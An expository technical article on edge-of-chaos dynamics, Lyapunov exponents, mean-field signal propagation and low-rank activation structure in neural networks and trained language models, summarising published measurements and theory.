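# Edge-of-chaos dynamics and low-rank structure in the activations of large language models

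## What do "edge of chaos" and "low-rank structure" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the process, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. "Edge of chaos" and "low-rank structure" describe how these vectors behave.

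In the physics of dynamical systems, a network is at the edge of chaos when a very small change to an activation neither dies away nor blows up as the computation goes on. Low-rank structure is a term from linear algebra, and it means that activations vary along far fewer directions than the network has units. The two ideas are easy to confuse because research on both uses the same matrices.

### The residual stream

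Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither of them replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. For one block:

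h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters block l, and f is what the block computes. Each block has its own f, which also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens because of attention. h(l) has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and up to tens of thousands in larger models.

Elhage and colleagues point out two properties of the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. No single coordinate is special, since one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get the same behaviour, so both descriptions are in terms of directions rather than individual units.

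### Layer time and token time

Order and chaos are properties of processes that run in time, but a transformer has no built-in time variable. There are two obvious ways to define one.

In layer time, the state is the residual stream and each block is one step. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the block equation has the form of an Euler step, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. The fit is loose because every block has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step. The process also lasts only between 6 and about 100 steps, whereas textbook definitions of chaos assume a process that continues forever.

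In token time, one step is a complete pass through the layers, after which a token is chosen and added to the context for the next pass. This process can run for much longer, but its state is the whole context, which grows at every step, and the choice of token usually involves random sampling. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use "vertical" for the trajectory that follows one token up through the layers and "horizontal" for the one that follows the newest token, at a fixed layer, as the text grows.

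Some studies simplify token time to make the mathematics tractable. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, holds the prompt fixed and, instead of a sampled token, feeds back the average token embedding, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. This gives a deterministic map on a state of fixed size. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the map leads to either repeating text or chaos, depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network. Jones states that ordinary sampled generation is a different system. Results also do not transfer between layer time and token time. A model's layers could damp small disturbances while its texts still diverge, because a single changed token alters the input to every later step.

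### How a disturbance grows

If a layer's input h changes by a small amount δ, its output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the input. A residual block adds an update f(h) to its input, so its Jacobian is J = I + ∂f/∂h, where I is the identity matrix. For one token in Llama 3.1 8B, J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Multiplying the Jacobians of several layers gives the approximate effect of a small change across all of them.

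Any matrix takes some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by a factor called a singular value. The largest singular value, σ_max, is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Eigenvalues are more familiar, but they can miss this growth. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every input. Yet applying it once turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Matrices that can do this are called non-normal, and Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are strongly non-normal. This temporary growth matters because the process has only 32 steps.

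The Lyapunov exponent turns growth into a rate per step. Over K steps:

λ = (1/K) · ln σ_max(J_K · … · J_1)

Over a fixed K, this is a finite-time exponent, the only kind available in layer time. A push of size δ grows roughly like δ·e^(λK) in the worst direction. If λ is negative, disturbances fade and nearby inputs end up in nearly the same state, so the dynamics are called ordered. If λ is positive, nearby states separate exponentially. The edge of chaos is the boundary at λ = 0. Physicists count it as one kind of criticality, the condition of a system at a phase transition. It is appealing for deep networks because a difference between two inputs can survive many layers there. Mean-field theory, which averages over very wide random layers, makes this argument precise for networks before training.

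Chaotic motion must have a positive exponent, stay within bounds, and never settle into a repeating cycle. Repeatedly applying a matrix that doubles every vector gives a positive exponent, but the motion isn't chaotic because it grows without bound. Over a few dozen layers, a positive finite-time exponent is best treated as a measure of sensitivity.

### A network with two directions

Suppose a network's state has two directions, and each layer multiplies the first by 1.1 and the second by 0.5. After ten layers the factors are 1.1^10 ≈ 2.59 and 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001. The largest singular value of the product of the ten layer matrices is 2.59, so the exponent is positive, at ln(2.59)/10 ≈ 0.095 per layer. The product is also nearly rank-one, so almost any small change to the input changes the output almost entirely along the first direction.

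Changing the factors shows how little one property says about the other.

| Factors per layer | Factors after ten layers | Exponent per layer | Share of squared singular values in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.5 | 2.59 and 0.001 | 0.095 | over 99.99% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.00 and 0.001 | 0 | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.001 | −0.105 | over 99.99% |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 2.59 and 2.59 | 0.095 | 50% |

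The exponent depends only on the top factor, while the rank also depends on how much smaller the other factors are, and any gap grows with depth. At the example's exponent of 0.095 per layer, a 32-layer model would magnify a push about 21 times. A push of one millionth would need about 145 layers to reach size one, which is more than almost any language model has.

### Where the states lie

So far everything has concerned the response to a push. To describe where activations lie, one collects many of them at a given layer, from many tokens of ordinary text, subtracts their mean μ, and computes the covariance matrix:

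C = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the principal directions of the cloud of points, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The cloud is low-rank if a few eigenvalues account for most of the total variance. This is a matter of degree, and there are several ways to count the dimensions from the eigenvalues. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that two of the 768 directions at the final layer of GPT-2 small hold 90% of the variance. In Pythia-70m, another small model, it takes 309 of 512 directions to reach 90%.

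A low-rank Jacobian and a low-rank cloud are different things, as the two-direction network shows. If its inputs have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 along the first direction and 10,000 along the second, then after ten layers the spreads are 2.59 and about 9.8, and about 93% of the variance lies along the second direction. But the response to a push lies almost wholly along the first, so the cloud is widest in the direction in which the network is least sensitive. A linear map with Jacobian J turns a cloud with covariance C into one with covariance JCJᵀ, so the output cloud depends on both the Jacobian and the spread of the inputs.

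Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers and found an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised spectrum, and it roughly counts the directions that matter. The layers' combined response to small changes in their input is therefore concentrated in about seven directions. The activations themselves spread over most of the space. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that, at the middle layer of the same model, their effective rank is about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream, based on 10 million vectors of each type.

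The exact ratio means little. Fernando and Guitchounts gave each block a single token with no context, which switches off the mixing between tokens, and the activation study left out rare vectors with extreme norms. Training also accounts for only part of the narrowness. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and about 42 after. The 326 may be too low, because the method kept at most 512 directions as it multiplied. Still, a claim that a language model is "low-dimensional" can be about its response or its cloud, so it is important to check which is meant.

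### Edge of stability and low-rank weights

The edge of stability, which is easily confused with the edge of chaos, concerns training. Gradient descent changes a network's weights with step size η, and its stability depends on the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights). On a simple quadratic loss with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the distance grows when a exceeds 2/η. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8 and the distance shrinks. With η = 0.11, it is −1.2 and the weights swing back and forth ever more widely.

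Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that in real networks the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This holds for gradient descent on the full training set, which practitioners almost never use. With the usual random batches, the sharpness does not level off at a fixed value. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the same threshold from a function of the weights at two consecutive steps.

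The edge of stability is related to the edge of chaos, since in both cases a multiplier has size one, and Farid puts the two in the same row of a table of dynamical concepts. But the edge of stability describes how the weights change during training. Once training stops there is no step size, so the edge of stability has no meaning for the finished model, although the Lyapunov exponent of the model's forward pass still does.

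Low-rank activations are also easily confused with low-rank weights. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that "low-rank" can describe: the weight matrices, the adapters added during fine-tuning (as in LoRA), the gradients during training, and the activations. Low rank in one does not imply low rank in another. If all the inputs to a layer lie in a plane, a full-rank weight matrix maps them to outputs that also lie in a plane. Conversely, a block with low-rank weights can only add a low-rank update, but the stream it adds to may already vary in every direction.

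In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) report that features are low-rank but weights are not. They used this to remove a third of the parameters of an image-recognition transformer with a 0.23% loss of accuracy. *IMPACT* (2025) uses the same observation to compress large language models. "Activations" there means the outputs of individual linear layers, so the finding is compatible with a residual stream that occupies 90% of its dimensions.

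### Reading and monitoring a model

Researchers who want to know what a model is computing may look at different directions in its activations depending on whether they choose those that vary most or those that most affect the output. Quemy tested this on GPT-2 small by pushing its final-layer state in different directions, each time by 5% of the state's typical length, and measuring how far the next-token probabilities moved. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance moved them by 0.12 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. Keeping only the top-variance directions, a common first step in simplifying activations, would therefore have discarded most of what affects the output. GPT-2 is the extreme case, but in the final layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5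 the high-variance directions are roughly the ones that matter for the output.

Flagging unusual states in a deployed model requires an estimate of where ordinary states lie, and low-rank structure makes that estimate easier to compute. Predicting whether a run would come out the same way twice requires knowing how disturbances grow. Jones repeated feedback loops in the smallest model, changing only how the software grouped requests into batches, which alters the rounding in the last digits. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. An investigator who replays a logged run to find out what went wrong needs to know how often this happens in ordinary generation, which has to be measured separately.

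## What does the edge of chaos explain about networks before training?

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so one can calculate how a disturbance will grow instead of measuring it. The calculation accounts well for how deep a network can be and still learn.

The idea comes from recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers found that activity in large, randomly connected recurrent networks dies out when the connections are weak and becomes chaotic when they are strong. In 2004, Bertschinger and Natschläger fed streams of random bits into recurrent networks and trained a simple readout to compute functions of the recent bits, such as their parity. The readout did best when the network was near the boundary between order and chaos. In an ordered network, the effects of recent inputs fade too quickly, while in a chaotic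 one, nearly identical input histories lead to states that look unrelated. An untrained deep network resembles a recurrent one with new random weights at every step, so similar mathematics describes how activity changes from layer to layer.

### The mean-field calculation

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out the theory for plain deep networks, which have neither attention nor residual connections. Each layer computes

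h(l+1) = W·φ(h(l)) + b

where φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, applied to each unit separately. The weights are independent random numbers with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer, and the biases b have variance σ_b². Each unit adds up many small independent terms, so across a wide layer the values follow a bell curve around zero. A single number, the variance q, then describes the whole layer:

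q(l+1) = σ_w² · E[φ(√q(l) · z)²] + σ_b²

Here z is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average over z. Mean-field theory is named for this averaging. In tanh networks, q usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

Now suppose that two inputs to a layer differ by a small vector δ. In unit i of the next layer they differ by the sum over j of W_ij · φ′(h_j) · δ_j. When we square this and average over the random weights, the cross terms vanish, which means that each layer multiplies the squared difference by

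χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

The network is ordered if χ is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. Because χ applies to squared lengths, the corresponding Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln χ. This exponent describes the growth rate in a typical direction, not in the direction of fastest growth.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used χ to calculate a correlation depth. In the ordered phase, this depth is −1/ln χ, the number of layers over which a squared difference shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. It becomes infinite at the edge of chaos.

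In a tanh network without biases, the signal on the ordered side shrinks towards zero, where tanh has a slope of 1, so χ equals the weight variance σ_w². On the chaotic side, larger weights also push the units into the flat parts of tanh, which cancels most of the extra stretching. A weight variance of 1.1 gives a χ of only about 1.003, and χ doesn't reach 1.1 until the variance is about 1.96.

| χ | Weight variance | What happens to a small squared difference | Factor after 50 layers |
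|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | shrinks by a factor of e every 9.5 layers | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | no exponential growth or decay | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 1.96 | grows by a factor of e every 10.5 layers | 117 |

The middle row is exact only at the fixed point, q = 0. A real signal starts above zero and tanh squashes it slightly at every layer, so q falls roughly as 1/(2l). After 300 layers, q is still about 0.002, whereas 0.9^300 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The factor of 117 holds only while the difference is small, because tanh keeps the activations bounded.

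### What each phase does to dimension

In the ordered phase, the activations of different inputs converge to a single point. Without biases, the activations shrink towards zero, but the angles between them stay largely the same because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and a wide random linear layer preserves angles. With biases, each layer adds the same random vector to every input's activations, and all inputs converge to the same nonzero activation.

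In the chaotic phase, similar inputs move apart until the angle between them reaches a fixed value. Without biases, that angle is 90 degrees, the same as between two unrelated random vectors, so a very deep network retains no trace of how similar the inputs were.

Poole and colleagues showed the effect on a whole set of inputs by passing a circle through three random tanh networks with different weight variances. With large weights, the circle had become a tangled curve by the tenth layer, and its variance was spread more evenly over the principal directions. The curve's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is still one, because a point's position on the original circle determines its position on the curve. Chaos therefore raises a variance-based count of dimensions by spreading the same information over more directions. A low count in an untrained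 network may mean only that the network has lost information about its input.

### How deep a network can be

Training also needs information to travel backwards, because gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss layer by layer from the output. Schoenholz and colleagues derived that the squared gradient is multiplied by the same χ at each layer it passes backward through, under the approximation that the backward pass uses fresh random weights. Gradients should therefore vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. In random networks of 240 layers, the measured gradients vanished and exploded over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

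Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Networks learned if they were no deeper than about six correlation depths. For χ = 0.9, this rule gives a limit of about 57 layers. The factor of six is empirical, and they had no explanation for it.

Dropout, a common training method that switches off random units at each step, provided a further test. It makes even two identical inputs produce different activations. In theory, any amount of dropout removes the critical point and makes the correlation depth finite, while gradients can remain stable in size. Dropping 1% of units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. This suggests that the loss of correlations between inputs limits depth even when gradients are stable.

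The theory predicts whether a network will learn, but not how well it will generalise. The networks that trained successfully reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but their test accuracy was 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

### Residual connections soften the boundary

Unlike a plain layer, which replaces its input, a residual block adds to it. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, repeated the calculation for random networks with residual connections and found that the quantities that change exponentially with depth in plain networks mostly change more slowly than that in residual ones.

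In the tanh case, each block adds an update of bounded size, so the squared length of the state grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. By layer l, one more block changes the state by a relative amount of about 1/l. Multiplying many factors 1 − a/l gives a power law, l^(−a), instead of an exponential. In the simplest tanh version, the cosine similarity of two inputs approaches its final value as l^(−0.36). If this held from the first layer, about a quarter of the original gap would remain after 50 layers, compared with 0.5% for a plain network with χ = 0.9. Gradients still grow with depth, but only exponentially in the square root of depth.

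A network like this drifts across the boundary between order and chaos so slowly that it is still near the boundary at practical depths, so its designers don't have to tune the weights as finely. But this result depends on the nonlinearity. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the state's length grows exponentially, and simulated networks overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers.

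Yang and Schoenholz also trained residual networks on MNIST to test which quantities predict accuracy. Gradient growth predicted accuracy in tanh networks, and the distance between two inputs after they pass through the network predicted it in ReLU networks. The angle between inputs, which is used to distinguish order from chaos, did not predict accuracy in either case. These networks had no convolutions or batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations using the statistics of a batch), so the result may not carry over to standard residual networks.

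### Why attention needs help

Attention can cause collapse in a second way. For a text of n tokens, a layer's activations form a matrix with one row per token, and an attention head outputs weighted averages of these rows, up to a linear map. Repeated averaging makes the rows more alike. When they become identical, the matrix has rank one, and the activations no longer distinguish one token from another.

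Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how quickly this happens in a network made only of attention layers. Let r be the distance between the activation matrix and the nearest matrix with identical rows. Up to constants, each layer replaces r with at most r³. If all tokens used the same attention weights, one layer would give them all the same output. The weights differ between tokens only by an amount of order r², and they act on vectors that differ by r, so the outputs differ by an amount of order r³. If the constants equal one, a starting distance of 0.5 falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and about 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. The proof requires small weights, but the collapse was much more widespread in the experiments.

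Dong and colleagues tested this on three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using short excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the rows rapidly became alike in all three models, both before and after training. The MLPs did not prevent this collapse, but removing residual connections from a trained model also gives its MLPs inputs unlike any they were trained on. The collapse did not occur with the connections in place. For the complete architecture, the theory shows only that a network with residual connections can avoid collapse for some settings of its weights, including one that switches attention off. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* found that collapse at initialisation hinders training.

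*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes attention, MLPs and residual connections in one calculation. It treats the tokens as particles that move through the layers. If every pair of tokens starts at the same angle, two numbers describe the whole arrangement: the squared length of each token's vector and the dot product of each pair. Attention pulls the particles together, while an MLP can push them apart if its weights are large enough.

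In the ordered phase the pull is stronger, and all tokens end up on one line. In the chaotic phase they settle at equal angles to one another, forming the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron). A line has one dimension and a simplex with n corners has n − 1, so the dimension jumps from nearly the lowest possible to nearly the highest at the transition. For one choice of residual strengths, the transition occurred when the standard deviation of the MLP weights, σ_w, reached about 2. The predictions closely matched simulations of 16-layer transformers with 256 tokens and 64 dimensions.

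In transformers, unlike in plain networks, forward signals and gradients have separate boundaries between order and chaos. Cowsik and colleagues derive one exponent for the angles between tokens and another for the gradients. The angles can either converge or spread, and the gradients can either vanish or explode, so there are four phases. In their experiments, the two exponents calculated before training predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest where both were zero.

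This version of the theory comes closest to a language model, but it simplifies a lot. Each layer has one attention head, and every token can attend to every other, whereas tokens in a text-generating model attend only to earlier ones. It also scales down the residual branch to keep the vectors' lengths stable, while a standard transformer adds updates at full strength.

### Avalanches through the layers

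The edge of chaos is a curve of combinations of weight variance and bias variance. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) point out that very deep networks train poorly along this curve except where the bias variance is very small. They attribute this to the strength of each signal, which quickly settles to a value that no longer depends on the input, even though the correlation between two inputs can survive.

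They therefore look at a different critical point, where the signal strength √q first stays above zero. Without biases, the mean-field equation gives q* ≈ ½(1 − 1/σ_w²) when the weight variance σ_w² is just above 1. The susceptibility, the rate at which the final signal strength changes with the weight variance, is about 1.0 at a variance of 1.1 and 3.5 at 1.01, and becomes infinite at 1. Biases keep the signal from dying out, which smooths the transition and makes the susceptibility's peak finite. Ghavasieh and colleagues call the line of these peaks "Widom-like", after a similar line in the physics of fluids. This line meets the edge of chaos only at a weight variance of 1 and a bias variance of 0.

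One test for criticality uses avalanches, a term from neuroscience for a burst of activity between two silences. A random tanh network has no silences, so the strength of the input serves as a threshold, and an avalanche ends at the first layer where the signal drops below it. The avalanche's duration D is the number of layers before that one, and its size S is the signal's total excess over the threshold in those layers, multiplied by √N. If the input has strength 0.1 and the next layers have strengths of 0.12, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09, the avalanche lasts three layers and its size is 0.08·√N.

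Ghavasieh and colleagues recorded about four million avalanches in networks 3,000 layers deep and 25 to 1,000 units wide. The networks had no biases, and their weight variances were just above 1. Avalanche sizes and durations both followed power laws, so they had no typical scale. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. The size exponent means that the probability density falls by a factor of about 22 when avalanche size increases tenfold.

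Power laws alone are weak evidence, as neuroscientists have learned from brain recordings. Here the researchers had also chosen the weight variances that made the distributions straightest on a logarithmic plot. In theory, average avalanche size should grow with duration D as D^γ, where γ is (1.53 − 1)/(1.34 − 1), or about 1.56. The researchers measured a γ of 1.53 in the widest network. The average shapes of short and long avalanches also fell on one curve after rescaling, with a best-fitting γ of 1.58 ± 0.11. These figures match those for Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its magnetisation changes in small jumps.

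The exponents also match those of a much simpler process, an unbiased random walk. The time until the walk first drops below its starting point follows a power law with exponent 3/2, the area under the walk up to that time has exponent 4/3, and γ is 3/2. In a random network of finite width, signal strength takes small random steps from layer to layer, and near the critical variance it has almost no tendency to rise or fall. So the exponents fit a critical point, but they don't require any collective behaviour among the units beyond this balance between growth and decay.

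### Does susceptibility predict learning?

Ghavasieh and colleagues also trained tanh networks from different starting points. Each network had 300 layers of 300 units and was trained for 10 passes through 25,600 MNIST images. Only the networks initialised in the region of high susceptibility learned. As bias variance grew, this region narrowed and moved towards larger weights, and at a bias variance of about 0.006 no network learned. Without biases, wider networks began to learn closer to the critical weight variance of 1, as expected if the sharp transition exists only at infinite width. Deeper networks learned from a smaller range of initial weights.

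They repeated the experiment with 38,400 images from CIFAR-10. The correlation between the weight variance at the susceptibility peak and the variance at which learning began was 0.98 for MNIST and 0.99 for CIFAR-10. The correlation between the logarithm of the peak's height and the width of the trainable region was 0.83 for MNIST and 0.58 for CIFAR-10.

Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that peak susceptibility predicts trainability better than distance from the edge of chaos does. Their best evidence is that the peak and the trainable region both fade as bias variance grows, while the edge of chaos persists. The correlations for position are weaker evidence, because the edge of chaos also moves towards larger weights as bias variance grows and so could have a high correlation too. They give no matching figure for it.

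The training budget also matters. Schoenholz and colleagues trained very deep networks near the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.05, about eight times the level at which the later MNIST networks failed. One of their MNIST experiments ran for 14,000 steps, against 2,000 in the later study, so some of the networks that failed may just have been learning slowly. All the accuracies in the later study are for training images, so they show how easily a network learns but not how well it generalises.

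Even a well-chosen network is not exactly at the critical point. Practitioners usually scale inputs to a strength of about 1, ten times the strength in the main avalanche experiments. Raising the input strength from 0.1 to 1.7 moved the best weight variance from about 1.005 to 1.05 and lowered the susceptibility peak. Ghavasieh and colleagues therefore describe these networks as quasi-critical, meaning that strong inputs keep them near a critical point but not at it, and their response is large but finite.

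### Untrained ResNets

The same study includes three residual networks for image recognition, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, all with random weights. Its finding that they "operate near a critical point" therefore applies to untrained networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues state that they excluded training, and note that training would also adjust the batch normalisation layers.

The ResNets needed a different definition of an avalanche because their layers vary in width and function. Each layer got its own threshold, based on the mean and standard deviation of its activity. The power laws were less clean than in the tanh networks, and γ was about 2 instead of 1.5. This value fits mean-field directed percolation, a standard model of activity that either spreads or dies out. Susceptibility peaked when the scale parameter of batch normalisation was near 1, and earlier work by others had found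 that performance worsens above that value.

The study did not test transformers, and it suggests that trained networks will not generally remain near criticality, because a task introduces scales of its own. Training also undermines the mean-field formulas, which assume that the weights are independent of one another. Trained weights depend on one another and on the data, so the initial variances no longer determine how a disturbance grows.

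## Do trained language models operate near criticality?

Mean-field formulas cannot describe how training changes the weights, so researchers have to measure how a disturbance grows in a trained model. They have measured this growth from layer to layer, through repeated runs of a single layer, and from token to token. Trained language models are sensitive to small changes, but the evidence that they are near a critical point is much weaker.

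A positive Lyapunov exponent shows sensitivity to small perturbations. An exponent near zero is consistent with the edge of chaos but doesn't establish it, because a network that copied its input would also have an exponent of zero. Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with the branching ratio, the average number of neurons that one active neuron sets off, which should equal one at a critical point. Ghavasieh and colleagues note that they now prefer stricter tests, such as whether the sizes and durations of avalanches follow power laws with compatible exponents. The main measurements on language models, by Farid and by Jaca and colleagues, did not include such a test.

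### Growth across layers during training

Farid measured finite-time exponents in two small Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers, the other with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Farid treated each block as a map on the residual streams of all 16 tokens in a short text, so the results include the effects of tokens on each other, which the exact Jacobians of models with 7–8 billion parameters leave out. All figures are averages over eight prompts.

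The per-layer exponent is the logarithm of the block's largest singular value minus the logarithm of the factor by which the residual stream's norm grows. If a block stretches a disturbance tenfold and doubles the residual stream's norm, the disturbance grows fivefold relative to the stream, so the exponent is ln 5, or about 1.6.

Over training, the mean per-layer exponent rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one, and it was still rising at the last checkpoint. By then, a typical layer could stretch a disturbance about tenfold relative to the state. But early in training, at step 128, the exponent of the smaller model's last layer fell from 0.53 to 0.22 before all the layers began to expand.

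The exponent for the whole stack of layers changed much less. In the smaller model it rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 per layer and had settled by training step 4,000 of 143,000. In the larger model it rose from 0.45 to 0.58.

Individual layers can become more sensitive without the whole model doing so if they stretch different directions. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the next multiplies the second by 10, each layer has a largest singular value of 10, but together they stretch any disturbance by 10, not 100. Farid measured this alignment with a coherence ratio, which is the logarithm of the actual stretch across all layers divided by what it would be if every layer stretched the same direction. The ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. The six layers of the trained 70M model stretch a disturbance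 by a factor of about 700, compared with about 100 million if they were perfectly aligned.

### Is 1.1 per layer close to zero?

The whole-stack exponent, unlike the per-layer ones, includes the growth of the residual stream itself, so the factor of 700 over six layers is weaker evidence against edge-of-chaos dynamics than it appears. The stream's norm grows as each block adds to it, and the model rescales the stream before computing next-token probabilities. A disturbance that grows only as fast as the stream therefore has no more influence on the output than it had at the start.

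Farid doesn't report a whole-stack exponent relative to the state, but one can calculate it from the other figures. In the trained 70M model, the logarithm of the total stretch is 6 × 1.1 = 6.6. Dividing this by the coherence of 0.36 gives 18.3, the sum of the logarithms of the six layers' separate stretches. The relative exponents add up to 6 × 2.32 = 13.9. Subtracting 13.9 from 18.3 gives 4.4, the logarithm of the growth in the state's length, so the length grows by a factor of about 80.

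| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-stack exponent per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Total stretch in the top direction | 185 | 700 | 220 | 1,050 |
| Growth in the state's length | 27 | 80 | 27 | 270 |
| Stretch relative to the state | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The last two figures for each trained model could be off by a factor of about three because the published numbers are rounded. Even so, the fastest-growing disturbance grows only about tenfold or less relative to the state across the model. That is an exponent of roughly 0.4 per layer in the trained 70M model and 0.1 in the 160M model, which is much closer to zero.

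But the relative stretch is about the same before training. If these models are near the edge of chaos, their architecture and initial weights put them there, as the mean-field theory of residual networks would suggest. The calculation also uses the combined length of all 16 token vectors. If one token's vector is far longer than the rest, as often happens in language models, the disturbance may grow more relative to an ordinary token's vector than the calculation shows. The result also comes from only two very small models reading very short texts.

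### Which parts of a block stretch a disturbance?

Jaca and colleagues looked inside the blocks of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before answering. They repeated this analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got similar results.

In every layer, the MLP's largest singular value was above one. The MLP also lengthened randomly chosen disturbances on average, except in the first few layers. Attention could stretch disturbances in every layer too. A disturbance changes both the vectors that attention averages and the weights in the average. The weights would not change if each token attended to only one other token with complete certainty, but attention was much more widely spread, with an entropy between 40% and 80% of the maximum.

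The largest factor by which attention stretched a disturbance grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Copying alone can produce this growth. If 100 later tokens all copy one disturbed token, the combined disturbance has ten times the norm of the original, although it is no larger in any single token.

Normalisation works in the other direction. It divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and removes the part of a disturbance that points along the vector. Jaca and colleagues compare this to the folding that keeps a chaotic system within bounds. However, their formula implies that normalisation shrinks disturbances only when this typical size is greater than one, and enlarges them when it is smaller.

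Even if attention or the MLP stretches a disturbance, the whole block may not, because the residual connection adds the original disturbance back. For example, if an MLP multiplies a disturbance by −1.5, adding the original leaves −0.5 times the original, which is half its initial size. Jaca and colleagues therefore also followed small disturbances through complete blocks. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, as expected if Jacobians describe the process well.

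In this profile, sensitivity varies with depth, which a single average exponent would hide. According to a brief description by Jaca and colleagues, Li and others (2025) introduced "quasi-Lyapunov exponents" to measure sensitivity layer by layer and argued that reasoning arises from a chaotic process of extracting information. However, a positive exponent over a fixed number of layers shows only sensitivity, which is not enough to establish chaos.

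### Evidence from image classifiers

Vock and Meisel (2025) make the broadest claim that trained networks are critical in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*. They analysed 80 pretrained networks and concluded that a decade of progress had moved successful designs towards criticality. All 80, including some vision transformers, are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the study includes no language models.

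All the networks had positive exponents. Newer networks tended to have smaller exponents (rank correlation of −0.46 between year and exponent), and networks with smaller exponents tended to be more accurate. The exponent and a version of the branching ratio, separately or together, accounted for 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for the number of parameters and modules.

Vock and Meisel's branching measure is the average size of the network's outputs divided by the average size of its inputs. This differs from counting how many neurons one neuron sets off, and it depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by ten makes both the outputs and the largest singular value from input to output ten times as large. Yet the highest-scoring class for each image stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. The value at which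 the network counts as critical therefore has no special meaning for accuracy. The correlation may arise because better training methods also discourage extreme outputs.

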